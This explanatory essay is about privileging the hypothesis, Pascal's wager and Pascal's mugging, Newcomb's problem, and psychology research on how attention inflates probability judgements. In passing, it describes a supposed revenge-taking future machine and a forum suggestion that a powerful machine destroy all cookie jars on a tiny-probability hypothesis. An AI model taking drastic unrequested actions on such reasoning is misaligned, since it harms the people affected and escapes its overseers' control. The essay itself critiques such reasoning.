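# Privileging the hypothesis: when merely possible punishing or friendly agents should not change decisions

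## What is privileging a hypothesis, and what does attention do to belief?

Privileging the hypothesis is the error of singling out one hypothesis for attention without evidence that favours it over its many rivals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, named it in his 2009 essay *Privileging the Hypothesis*.

The error bears on a family of arguments that move from the possibility of a powerful agent to advice about how to act now. The agent might be a god who punishes unbelief, a stranger with magical powers who demands money, a future machine that takes revenge on people who did not help to build it, or the operator of a simulated world who rewards kindness. Philosophers have debated the best known of these arguments, Pascal's wager, since the seventeenth century. The harm or good such an agent could do has no obvious limit. A *merely possible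 agent* is one whose existence involves no contradiction but for whom there is no specific evidence.

Yudkowsky's example is an ordinary murder investigation. Police in Largeville, a town of a million people, are investigating a fatal stabbing in an alley, with no fingerprints or witnesses. One detective admits that nothing points to any particular resident, then suggests that they consider Mortimer Q. Snodgrass, of 128 Ordinary Lane, because he could have done it. The detective doesn't claim that Snodgrass is guilty and only asks colleagues to spend some time on the idea. Yudkowsky considers that request a mistake in itself, and thinks a detective who makes it without evidence is persecuting Snodgrass.

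### How much evidence it takes to single something out

Probability theory makes the complaint exact. A hypothesis is a claim, such as "Snodgrass did it", and its prior probability is how probable it is before one considers the evidence. If the killer is one of Largeville's million residents and nothing distinguishes them, the prior probability for each is one in a million, or odds of 1 to 999,999. The odds after considering the evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

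A likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds, and that amount of evidence is one bit. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds one after another, so ten bits multiply them by 1,024 and twenty bits by 1,048,576. For Snodgrass:

(1 / 999,999) × 2^20 ≈ 1.05

It therefore takes about 20 bits of evidence to raise the odds that a particular resident, out of a million, is guilty to slightly better than even. The detective who picked a name at random has no evidence against that person.

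In Yudkowsky's variation, three detectives each nominate a personal enemy: Mortimer, who has brown hair; Frederick, who has black hair; and Helen, who is blonde. A witness then reports seeing a brown-haired person leave the alley, and the police conclude that Mortimer did it. Suppose half of Largeville has brown hair. The sighting is then twice as probable if Mortimer is the killer than if someone else is, so it provides one bit of evidence and raises his probability from one in a million to one in 500,000. The police reach near-certainty only because they have assumed, without noticing, that the killer is one of the three people they named.

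The same arithmetic lies behind what Yudkowsky calls "locating the hypothesis". Suppose one box in a billion contains a diamond, and each detector gives one bit of evidence because it always beeps at the diamond and also beeps at half of the empty boxes. Each pass removes about half of the remaining empty boxes. After 27 passes only about seven are left beside the diamond, which makes a short list of roughly ten. Each of ten equally likely candidates has odds of 1 to 9, and four more bits in favour of one raise its odds to 16 to 9, a probability of 64 per cent. (Three bits would give 8 to 9, just short of even.) So 27 of the 31 bits go into finding the short list and 4 into choosing from it. Anyone who begins with a short list and cannot explain how the candidates got onto it has skipped the step that requires most of the evidence.

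A positive result on a good test does not make an arbitrarily chosen suspect likely to be guilty either. One of the essay's readers pointed out that when a question has enough possible answers, a positive test on any single answer is more likely to be false than true. For example, a positive result from a forensic test that flags 99 per cent of guilty people and 1 per cent of innocent ones has a likelihood ratio of 99, which is strong evidence by ordinary standards. If Snodgrass tested positive, the probability that he was guilty would still be only about one in ten thousand, because the same test would flag some ten thousand innocent residents of Largeville.

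Calling a hypothesis possible doesn't make it more likely than its rivals, because, as another of those readers observed, everything is possible except contradictions such as a married bachelor. Yudkowsky describes how people argue from mere possibility: they dwell on the fact that nobody can disprove the idea, describe in glowing terms observations that might one day confirm it, and insist that each item of contrary evidence is inconclusive. He also holds that every added detail needs separate support before the whole deserves attention. For example, separate support is needed for the claims that a powerful agent exists, that it cares whether people perform a certain act, and that it punishes them for refusing rather than for complying.

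Deciding what to do also requires expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Suppose catching the killer is worth 10,000 days of police work to Largeville, and one day spent on the right suspect would settle the case. If the probability that Snodgrass is the killer is one in a million, investigating him uses a whole day for an expected return of a hundredth of a day. If a real clue raised that probability to one in a hundred, the expected return would be a hundred days. Because detectives have limited time, merely asking them to consider a suspect can be a mistake, even when nobody asserts anything about him. A large enough prize can make up for a small probability, however. If an arrest were worth a billion days, even the person whose name came out of the hat would seem worth a visit, though no more so than anyone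 else in town.

### Doubt spent in the wrong place

People often privilege a hypothesis by starting from honest uncertainty about something else. In Yudkowsky's example, a creationist finds a point on which evolutionary biologists disagree, says that nobody really knows which theory is right, and concludes that perhaps a designer did it. A biologist might be 90 per cent confident in the current account of how some organ evolved. The other 10 per cent belongs mostly to other natural accounts, such as a different order of steps, a different selective pressure, or an undiscovered ancestor. Some of it may properly belong to explanations that nobody has thought of. The creationist assigns the whole 10 per cent to a designer, and usually to one particular designer, even though other gods would explain the organ equally well.

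The essay's main target, however, is a view in physics, where the charge is much more open to dispute. Quantum mechanics describes a system by a wave function that contains many outcomes at once, but an observer sees only one. Collapse theories add a process that removes all the outcomes but one. The many-worlds interpretation adds no such process and accepts that all the outcomes occur, but its defenders have had trouble explaining the Born rule, which gives the probability of each observed result. In a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson granted that no concrete evidence favours collapse, but said that such evidence might still appear and that the Born rule remained a puzzle for many-worlds. Yudkowsky counts this reply as privileging the hypothesis. He thinks that an open question about the Born rule should spread doubt over quantum theories of the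 usual lawful kind, and that collapse would be unlike every other law in physics.

Several of the essay's readers were unpersuaded, and one applied its principle to the author's own argument, in what seems a fair objection. This reader wrote that collapse and many-worlds are not the only candidates. The wave function might be just a device for calculating probabilities, or apparent collapse might be an approximation to some small extra term in the equations. Evidence against collapse would then support all of these alternatives, not just many-worlds.

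Another objection from the same discussion matters more for imagined agents. It holds that a view nearly everyone has held deserves a hearing, just as an archaeologist does well to dig first on the hill where a tradition thousands of years old places Troy. This is partly right, because the fact that people put a hypothesis forward can be evidence for it. The strength of that evidence is again a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely people would be to say this if it were true than if it were false. People who lived near Troy knew where it was and could pass the knowledge on, so the ratio for the hill may be large. For a story about something that no teller could have observed, the ratio is close to 1. Yudkowsky himself accepts that how a suspect's name came up matters, since he allows the detective to act on an informant's hearsay that no court would admit.

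### Is it a fallacy at all?

One reader of the essay doubted that this was a logical error and saw it as only a bad habit for creatures with human biases. In this reader's view, a perfectly rational detective could pick a resident at random, hold the probability of guilt at one in a million, check the alibi and go on to the next resident without harm. Human detectives cannot, because once they have an idea in their heads they overreact to whatever seems to confirm it. Another reader objected that the move puts forward a conclusion without the evidence for it, and the reply was that nobody had put forward a conclusion.

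The objection is right that merely considering a hypothesis is not illogical, since considering it asserts nothing and an ideal reasoner considers every hypothesis. But the steps that usually follow are still mistakes. Any reasoner, whatever its psychology, is wrong to go from "he could have done it" to "there is a real chance that he did". The police's inference from the brown hair is also wrong, because it treats three names as a complete list without any support. Machines can make this mistake too. Another reader gave the example of speech-recognition software that has a fixed set of permitted phrases and turns any unexpected sentence into the nearest one. Every reasoner with limited time works from a short list, and the process that fills the list largely determines the answer.

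The milder practice is to ask others to keep a possibility in mind without claiming any particular probability for it. Whether this does harm depends on how attention affects human belief, which we can't determine by logic.

### Does attention raise belief?

Yudkowsky is confident that drawing attention to a hypothesis makes people more likely to believe it. He writes that getting people to think about one hypothesis in place of a trillion others accomplishes "a huge chunk of the work of persuasion", but he cites no experiments. Psychologists have run many relevant experiments since the 1970s. The main studies asked about elections, car trouble, diseases and the weather, mostly about events of middling probability, and never about punishing gods or kindly simulators. They can test whether attention raises belief, but estimating how much it does so for a one-in-a-billion agent requires extrapolation.

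The most direct test is to have people imagine an event and then ask how likely it is. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a companion experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season bowl game, but there was no such effect on their predictions of the team's season record. Some students also had to explain the imagined event, which had no additional effect.

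Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event likely when it comes easily to mind. The season record result is a reason for caution, since imagining the team did not change the students' forecast of its record, though it did change their other forecast.

Imagining an event can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues found that people who imagined having easily pictured symptoms thought the disease more likely to strike them than did people who only read the description. When the symptoms were hard to picture, imagining them lowered the estimate. So imagining a punisher with a face and a motive should raise belief in it more than imagining an abstract one, although these studies didn't test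 that.

Sherman and colleagues also recount an earlier field study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), in which homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. This is an effect on behavior, not just on stated probabilities, but it is weak evidence about belief because picturing those pleasures may simply make people want cable more.

In later studies, from 2021, Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues found that imagining a personalised scenario raised the perceived risk of viral transmission selectively among older adults, and that pairing imagined consequences with facts made people's sense of the risk more accurate. The MCAB Lab described this work in *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*. Imagination also changed beliefs here, but it made them more accurate because there were facts to pair it with, and there are no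 such facts for a merely possible agent.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is suggestive but harder to interpret. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) compared how often two American newspapers reported various causes of death with how often people thought those causes killed. Diseases killed almost a hundred times as many people as homicides did, but the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on diseases. With the true death rates held constant, people's estimates still correlated strongly with the deaths each paper reported (.89 for one paper and .85 for the other). Slovic and colleagues concede that newspapers may follow their readers' concerns as much as shape them.

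They also describe a case from biology that is closer to imagined dangers. Leading researchers on recombinant DNA felt bound by conscience to raise the remote risk that newly created organisms might escape and contaminate the world. The public debate grew heated, the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and many participants lost sight of the fact that the dangers were hypothetical. The scientists soon regretted having spoken. One anecdote proves little, and the risk may well have deserved discussion. Still, this is what we would expect if talking about a remote hazard makes it easier to imagine, and so more credible, whatever the evidence.

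### What happens to the rivals

Attention also helps Snodgrass because people forget the alternatives that aren't in front of them. The clearest demonstration is in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), where students saw a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might not start into branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, mischief, and "all other problems". They then divided every hundred failures among the branches. Other students saw a diagram with three of the named branches missing. Those causes were still possible, so their share should have moved to "all other problems", but most of it went to the named branches that remained. The experimenters repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about fifteen years of experience on average.

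| Who judged, and what they saw | Number of people | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full diagram | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full diagram | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

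The mechanics did only a little better than the students. A further study by Fischhoff and colleagues replicated the result and found that people with a pruned diagram also judged starting failure less likely overall. Adding detail to the branches made little difference, but splitting a branch in two made it seem more important. These results are the closest match in psychology to the three detectives and their enemies, because people know the list is incomplete and have a box for unlisted causes, yet still assign most of the probability to the listed ones.

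They may have had a decent reason, since a diagram from an expert presumably shows the main causes, and a branch's absence suggests that it matters little. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this by varying how credible the story behind the diagram was. They separately examined how people generated causes and sorted them into categories. They concluded that biased availability, the failure of unlisted causes to come to mind, was a broad threat to such estimates, so trust in the list does not fully explain the effect. Ambiguity about which cause belonged in which branch made the problem worse.

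Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). People, on this account, attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. If *s* stands for how much support a description seems to have, the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

"Unpacking" a description means spelling out the cases it covers. Unpacking the hypothesis H brings more support for it to mind and raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternative A lowers the judged probability of H. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, applied this to someone who judges a single candidate. The judge lumps all the other candidates together as a residue, as when the other 999,999 people in Largeville become "somebody else", and this residue seems to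 have less support than its members would have if considered one by one.

One of Tversky and Koehler's experiments parallels the Snodgrass case. They asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Nobody could think the digit was a hint from the experimenter, yet the estimates across the digits added up to well over 100 per cent. People overestimated how common each number of children was, even though it had been picked arbitrarily and the choice carried no information.

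Later results have been less consistent. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States to judge probabilities based on short descriptions. In one, Sarah was a happy eight-year-old who loved her stuffed animals, and some students judged how likely she was to hate "some types of pets". Others answered the same question with an example added, either a typical one ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or an untypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). Support theory implies that adding an example can never lower the estimate, but untypical examples did so on average. Across all the descriptions, the mean estimate was 56.2 with no example, 57.3 with a typical one, and 44.6 with an untypical one.

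Their remaining two groups fit Yudkowsky's view less well. These students saw the plain question, but first spent a minute memorising a list of words that included "tarantulas" or "horses". Their averages were 55.1 and 55.0, no different from those of students who had seen no list. Having the example in mind had no effect unless it was also part of the question. This counts against the idea that whatever people think about is thereby "in the running". It does not refute Yudkowsky, because memorising a word list for a minute is very different from brooding over a vengeful god all day.

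Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, likewise found that some sets of estimates added up to too much and others to too little. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman offer a plausible explanation in *Where do hypotheses come from?* They noticed that people follow the rules of probability fairly closely when given a list of hypotheses, but make systematic errors when they have to think of the hypotheses themselves. In their model, people think of a small sample of hypotheses and judge as if there were no others. A typical example in the question leads them to other likely cases, while a strange one fills the sample with unlikely cases. Two experiments produced both effects, as the model predicted. This places the problem where Yudkowsky did, at the stage when hypotheses come to mind. The finding about listed hypotheses seems to conflict with the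 fault-tree results, unless the difference depends on whether the list is complete.

A rival account needs no special power of attention at all. According to *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), people estimate a probability by recalling instances and counting, and they misread each instance with some small chance *d*. For an event whose true probability is *p*, the average estimate is then

(1 − 2d) × p + d

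With *d* at 5 per cent, an event with a true probability of one in a million gets an average estimate of just over 5 per cent. When people estimate *n* parts of a whole separately, each estimate adds its own error, so the estimates for the parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole by (n − 1) × d. For two hypotheses that exhaust the possibilities, the errors cancel and the estimates sum to 1, which is what experimenters find. The account cannot explain the fault-tree results, because random error would leave the average estimate of a 47 per cent share close to 47, and the students gave 14. But even if random error fully explained how people estimate rare events, it would still make the hypothesis about Snodgrass seem far too probable. Anyone asked to estimate the probability of one remote hypothesis will put it far too high, and nobody asks about the other 999,999.

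### From stated odds to choices

The comments on the essay include an old joke about a man who puts his chances of winning the lottery at fifty-fifty, because either he wins or he doesn't. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that the wording of a question can push people some way towards that answer. They asked either for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, or for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The questions are equivalent, but the first suggests two possibilities (Sunday is the hottest or it isn't) and the second suggests seven, one for each day. Across three such items, 49 per cent of answers to the many-way wording matched an even split among all the possibilities, against 19 per cent of answers to the two-way wording. In another of their studies, people first read an extract from a job candidate's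 letter of recommendation. Even with this evidence, their median estimate of the candidate's chance of success was 40 per cent under one wording and 23 per cent under the other.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of these studies with 603 Americans, following a plan that reviewers had approved before data collection began. The effect on stated probabilities appeared again for most of the questions, but it was smaller. They call the outcome a mostly successful replication, while FORRT, an organisation that keeps an atlas of replications, lists it as "mixed" in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*. "Does this god exist or not?" has the same two-way form as the question about Sunday, so someone who hears it may well start from a probability that comes entirely from the question's grammar.

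Only the study about decisions failed to hold up consistently. Fox and Rottenstreich offered people a choice between two options, with real rewards for some participants, and worded the riskier option in one of the two ways. With the two-way wording, 23 per cent chose the riskier option, compared with 11 per cent with the other wording, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Ding and Feldman used a much larger sample and found no consistent support for the effect. Wording can raise the probability people state for an event without reliably changing how willing they are to bet on it.

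## What must be probable before a possible agent gives a reason to act?

Suppose someone became certain that an enormously powerful being exists. She would still have no reason to light a candle for it. The being might never notice her, or might treat people the same whatever they do. It might even dislike candles and reward people who don't light them.

Lighting the candle does some good only if four things are true: the being exists and has the power she imagines, it notices this act, its response depends on the act, and that response is better for someone who lights the candle than for someone who refuses. It is easy to argue at length about the first condition and take the rest for granted.

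### The rule and where it comes from

Say the being could save a billion lives. Let S, the stakes, be the difference in value between the good response and the bad one, and let c be the cost of complying, in the same units. The expected utilities of the two choices are:

complying: P(good response if one complies) × S − c

refusing: P(good response if one refuses) × S

Subtracting the second from the first gives the rule. It makes sense to comply only if

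d × S > c

where d, the net probability difference, is how much more probable the good response is if one complies than if one refuses. The agent's existence matters only through d, and most of the ways in which an agent might exist add nothing to it:

| What is true | If she lights the candle | If she doesn't | Reason to light it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such being, or it doesn't notice | no response | no response | none |
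| It saves the lives whatever she does | saved | saved | none |
| It never saves them | not saved | not saved | none |
| It saves them only if the candle is lit | saved | not saved | for |
| It saves them only if the candle is unlit | not saved | saved | against |

The first three rows add the same amount to both choices, so they cancel in the subtraction. That leaves

d = P(exists and able) × P(notices) × [P(favours complying) − P(favours refusing)]

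with each factor conditional on the ones before it. P(notices), for example, is the probability that the being notices the candle, given that it exists and has the power. A being that built a simulated world in order to study the inhabitants might well notice a candle, while a machine in another galaxy probably wouldn't, so the second factor depends on what sort of being the first one is about.

The formula assumes that lighting the candle doesn't change the chance that the being exists or notices, which would be false if compliance helped to create the being. It also uses the same S for both kinds of being. If those that like candles would save a billion lives and those that dislike them would save ten billion, she has to calculate the two contributions separately.

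Multiplying the probabilities of a claim's steps can also mislead in the sceptic's favour. A cautious person who never puts any step above 80 per cent will arrive at 11 per cent at most after ten steps, even if every step is nearly certain. Splitting the claim into more steps would lower the result further without adding any evidence against the claim.

### The candle in numbers

The numbers here are invented. Let the probability that the being exists and is able be one in a million, and the probability that it then notices be one in a thousand. Given both, let there be a 30.01 per cent chance that it favours lighting the candle, a 29.99 per cent chance that it favours leaving it unlit, and a 40 per cent chance that its response doesn't depend on candles. The difference in the bracket is 0.0002, so

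d = 10^−6 × 10^−3 × 0.0002 = 2 × 10^−13

A stake of a billion lives (10^9) is then worth 0.0002 lives in expectation. If a charity could save a life for $5,000, 0.0002 lives is worth one dollar, so she shouldn't spend two dollars on the candle. If she had stopped at the first factor, she would have multiplied one in a million by a billion and valued the candle at a thousand lives.

With a stake of 10^20 lives, the same d is worth 20 million lives, which no ordinary loss could outweigh. Only S has changed. This calculation makes the large assumption that the first factor stays at one in a million even when the being's supposed power grows a hundred billion times. One proposed remedy is a prior probability that shrinks as the stakes grow.

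The bracket is the least reliable part. Nobody can tell 30.01 per cent from 29.99 per cent by introspection. If the two figures were swapped, d would be negative, and with the larger stake, 20 million lives would count against lighting the candle. Someone who can't tell which figure is larger therefore doesn't know whether lighting the candle would save or lose lives.

### Threats need promises

The theory of deterrence between states uses the same subtraction. In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2018) argues that the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the probability that a state carries it out if provoked, minus the probability that it does so if not provoked. So a state that is 90 per cent likely to attack whether or not it is provoked deters nobody, however terrible the attack would be.

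A threat works only if it comes with a promise to spare those who comply. Myerson thinks that weak states have more trouble making their threats believable, while powerful states have more trouble with their promises, because others suspect they will use their strength whenever it suits them. An adversary who expects concessions to bring only further demands may rationally prefer to fight at once. An imagined punisher with unlimited power would presumably have extreme difficulty making its promises believable. People who describe such an agent tend to explain in detail why it would punish refusal, but say much less about why it would keep its word to the obedient. Allies and neutral observers judge whether states keep their promises, and we know of no such audience for a being outside the world.

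Religious wagers need the same premises. *Four arguments against "Pascal's wager"* lists, among the premises a person must accept before the wager can persuade them, that deities observe and judge us and that suitable behaviour can change our fate in the afterlife. Some possible gods would fail the second condition. In *On Rescher On Pascal's Wager*, Graham Oppy describes a god who has fixed everyone's final destiny in advance, and a committee of gods with different entry requirements who take turns deciding, so admission has no consistent basis. Nicholas Rescher, whose defence of the wager Oppy is criticising, grants that the argument can't persuade people who trust that any god would forgive everyone. Even if the predestining god and the all-forgiving god watched every act and had infinite rewards to give, d would still be zero.

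### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is a standard philosophical puzzle about how to choose when another agent responds to a prediction of the choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised it and Robert Nozick published it in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. A person may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already guessed which the person will do. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the guess was that the person would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

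Let *a* be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the person makes. The expected winnings are:

one box: a × $1,000,000

both boxes: (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

On this reckoning, one-boxing is better when (2a − 1) × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000. The predictor's accuracy, *a*, must therefore be more than 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. This is the rule d × S > c again, where d is 2a − 1, S is the $1,000,000 at stake, and c is the $1,000 left behind.

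In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) gave the threshold in a general form, (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller prize divided by the larger. The threshold applies to the average of two probabilities: that the predictor is right if the person takes the $1,000, and that it is right if the person leaves it. Overall accuracy is not enough, because it can be high when this average is low. Suppose a benefactor fills the opaque box every time, in a town where nine people in ten take only that box. His "predictions" are right 90 per cent of the time, but he is right about all of the one-boxers and none of the two-boxers, so the average is 50 per cent. Leaving the $1,000 gains nothing, because the million is there in any case.

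The puzzle also works without a mysterious being. Lewis pointed out that any process that could support a prediction is enough, including the behavior of another person in the same position, even if the two people are not very similar. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither betrayed. Each prisoner's choice is some evidence of what the other will choose, so Lewis held that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

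Newcomb's problem, however, assumes most of what is in dispute about a merely possible agent. It stipulates that the predictor exists, has the money and has studied the chooser, so the first two factors of d are 1. If those factors had the values from the candle example, which multiply to one in a billion, the expected value of the million dollars would be a tenth of a cent, even with a perfect predictor.

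The method that gives 50.05 per cent belongs to evidential decision theory, which uses the probability of each outcome given that one performs the act. Causal decision theorists, including Lewis, reject this method. They hold that a choice should depend on what the act would cause, not on what it is evidence for. On their view, the probability of the million is the same for both choices, because nothing the person does now can change whether the money is in the box. So d is zero, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Lewis would take the $1,000 however reliable the predictor was.

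The main argument against the causal view is that people who take one box end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the causal view reply that the problem is an unusual one that rewards irrationality. Some add that it would be rational, before the prediction, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though actually taking one box would still be irrational.

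The two schools agree about a god who watches what people do and then judges them, because the act causes the god's response. They disagree about an agent that has already settled its response by predicting the act, or that the act cannot affect. An argument that relies on such an agent needs a contested view of rational choice as well as all its other premises.

### What a motive costs

Stories about possible agents usually give the agent a motive. For example, a being wants candles lit because it is lonely, or a machine takes revenge because it resents those who delayed its creation. The motive makes the story easier to believe, but a story with a motive cannot be more probable than the same story without it.

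The conjunction rule says that two claims can't both be true more often than either one is:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every case in which a being exists and is lonely is also a case in which it exists, so adding a detail like loneliness can't make a hypothesis more probable. It makes the hypothesis less probable unless the detail was already certain given the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a powerful being has a one in 100 chance of caring about candles. If it cares about them, it has a one in two chance of wanting them lit. If it wants them lit, there is a one in 1,000 chance that it does so because they remind it of a lost home. Even if some powerful being exists, the probability that it wants candles lit for that reason is then one in 200,000.

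People tend to judge a claim more probable when it includes a motive, although the added detail makes it less probable. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment in which 171 students in Vancouver read about Mr P., a mild-mannered and somewhat secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, who was under police investigation. They ranked four possible findings by probability. One of these was that he had killed an employee, and half of the students saw a version which added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. That version is less probable, because he might have killed for revenge or in self-defence. Yet half of the students who saw the motive ranked the killing as more likely than the finding that Mr P. was a drug addict, compared with 23 per cent of those who saw no motive.

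Professional forecasters did no better. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, one group gave an average estimate of 0.14 per cent for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average estimate of 0.47 per cent for the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. This seems to happen with a vengeful machine. A machine that resented the people who delayed it would quite probably punish them, and that high conditional probability makes the whole story seem more likely, including the resentment. In other problems of this type, suggesting a motive raised the judged probability of an act when the motive explained the act well, seemed fairly likely in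 itself, and wasn't the first explanation to come to mind, and a good storyteller will supply motives of this kind.

Yudkowsky's demand that every detail have its own support follows from this rule. In *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the Read the Sequences site, he recalls trying to explain his doubts about a futurist's theory to one of the futurist's admirers. The theory held that universes replicate through black holes, which advanced civilisations manufacture because universes have evolved to make them do so. Yudkowsky answered that universes are more likely to replicate for any reason than for that particular one. The futurist's support for replication did not also support the claims about black holes, civilisations and evolution.

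Evidence of a motive can still make the killing more probable, as it would if the police found a letter in which Mr P.'s employee offered to testify. The conjunction rule applies to details that people add to a story without new evidence.

The rule also doesn't make d small by itself. The bracket in the formula covers every being that favours complying, for any motive or none. In the example above, the chance that a powerful being wants candles lit for some reason or other is one in 200, and the chance that it wants them unlit is the same. The homesick being's vivid motive draws attention to its one in 200,000, which is only a small part of one side of the subtraction.

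### When the stakes have no limit

The decomposition exposes hidden assumptions, but it does not by itself settle cases with unlimited stakes. If S is infinite, any positive d makes d × S infinite, whether a factor is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. A note to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Pascal's wager makes a similar point. If God helps people to wager, God's existence may be more probable given that one wagers than given that one doesn't. This would change the calculation for a finite prize, but the expected utility of wagering for an infinite prize is infinite with or without such help, so long as the probability is positive and finite.

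Oppy disputes that last condition. A probability can be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Infinity multiplied by an infinitesimal could equal almost anything, so a person who gives God only an infinitesimal probability can't conclude that the expected reward is infinite. But the dispute then becomes whether d is infinitesimal or merely tiny, and we can't settle that with rough estimates of the factors.

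Vast but finite stakes cause nearly as much trouble. In an online discussion, *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, one participant argued that if a stranger threatens enough people, the threat can dominate a decision by shifting a probability by only one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol of zeros, where a googol is 10^100). A commenter called Kindly answered that so small a shift could tip the decision only if the probabilities on the two sides already balanced to within one in a googolplex. Kindly's answer is correct and follows directly from the rule. If d was 2 × 10^−13 before the stranger spoke, a change of one in a googolplex leaves it effectively unchanged.

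With this reply, however, the difficulty arises before anyone makes a threat, because with stakes that large a d of 2 × 10^−13 is already enough to determine the choice. Another participant saw this and suggested that, because the existence of monotheistic religions is weak evidence for a god who will torture people forever if they steal from the cookie jar, perhaps a powerful machine ought to destroy all the cookie jars. The participant didn't think this hypothesis would outweigh all the others, but thought some hypothesis would.

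## Do rival gods defeat Pascal's wager?

Blaise Pascal, a French mathematician of the seventeenth century who helped to found probability theory, did not try to prove that God exists. He thought that reason could not settle the question, that everyone has to live one way or the other anyway, and that believing is the better bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out the version that most philosophers discuss. Salvation has infinite value, and f1, f2 and f3 are ordinary finite amounts:

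| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

If *p* is the probability that God exists, the expected utilities are:

wagering for God: p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f1 = ∞

wagering against God: p × f2 + (1 − p) × f3 = some finite amount

Adding a finite amount to infinity, or multiplying it by any positive number, leaves it unchanged. A probability of one in a trillion therefore gives the same infinite expectation as a probability of one half. Pascal first assumed even odds, then saw that he didn't need them. The argument fails only for people who give God a probability that is zero or infinitesimal.

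Pascal also knew that people cannot believe at will, so Hájek's *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003) takes "wagering for God" to mean adopting a way of life that fosters belief and following it until death.

In Pascal's table, the net probability difference, d, equals p because the table contains one god, who rewards only belief. The many-gods objection is that the table should also include other possible gods, who reward other choices.

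### The imam and the perverse master

The French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could use Pascal's reasoning just as well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* describes the many-gods objection as a charge of begging the question. Anyone who draws up a decision table with one column for God and one for no god assumes that if a god exists, it is Pascal's.

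Suppose one possible god saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims. Christian belief and Muslim belief now both have infinite expected utility. Diderot has a good reply to anyone who uses the wager to argue for Christianity in particular, but it doesn't help the unbeliever, who still has only finite prospects. Adding a god who saves everybody doesn't help the unbeliever much either, because believers would be saved if either that god or their own existed.

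To answer the wager with a rival god, the unbeliever needs one who prefers unbelief. Craig Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, calls this the sceptic-favouring god, who saves non-believers at death and annihilates believers. The idea goes back at least to the English critic Leslie Stephen in 1898, and several later philosophers have used it. David Hume wrote something similar in the eighteenth century, though not about Pascal. Hume thought that if a divine being took offence at human follies, only philosophical sceptics would deserve its indulgence, because they suspend judgement on subjects beyond their capacity. Michael Martin's "perverse master", from 1983, punishes people who wager for him and rewards people who don't, but has no such respectable motive.

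An unbeliever's expected utility is infinite too, as long as she admits that the probability of these gods isn't zero. She can admit this without believing in either of them, and few philosophers would give a probability of zero to anything short of a contradiction.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, a god who offers only a finite reward does not count as a rival, which seems to rule out Kali and Odin. The rivals must also exclude one another, because a believer would have no problem if some common core of belief satisfied them all.

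### Two lottery tickets

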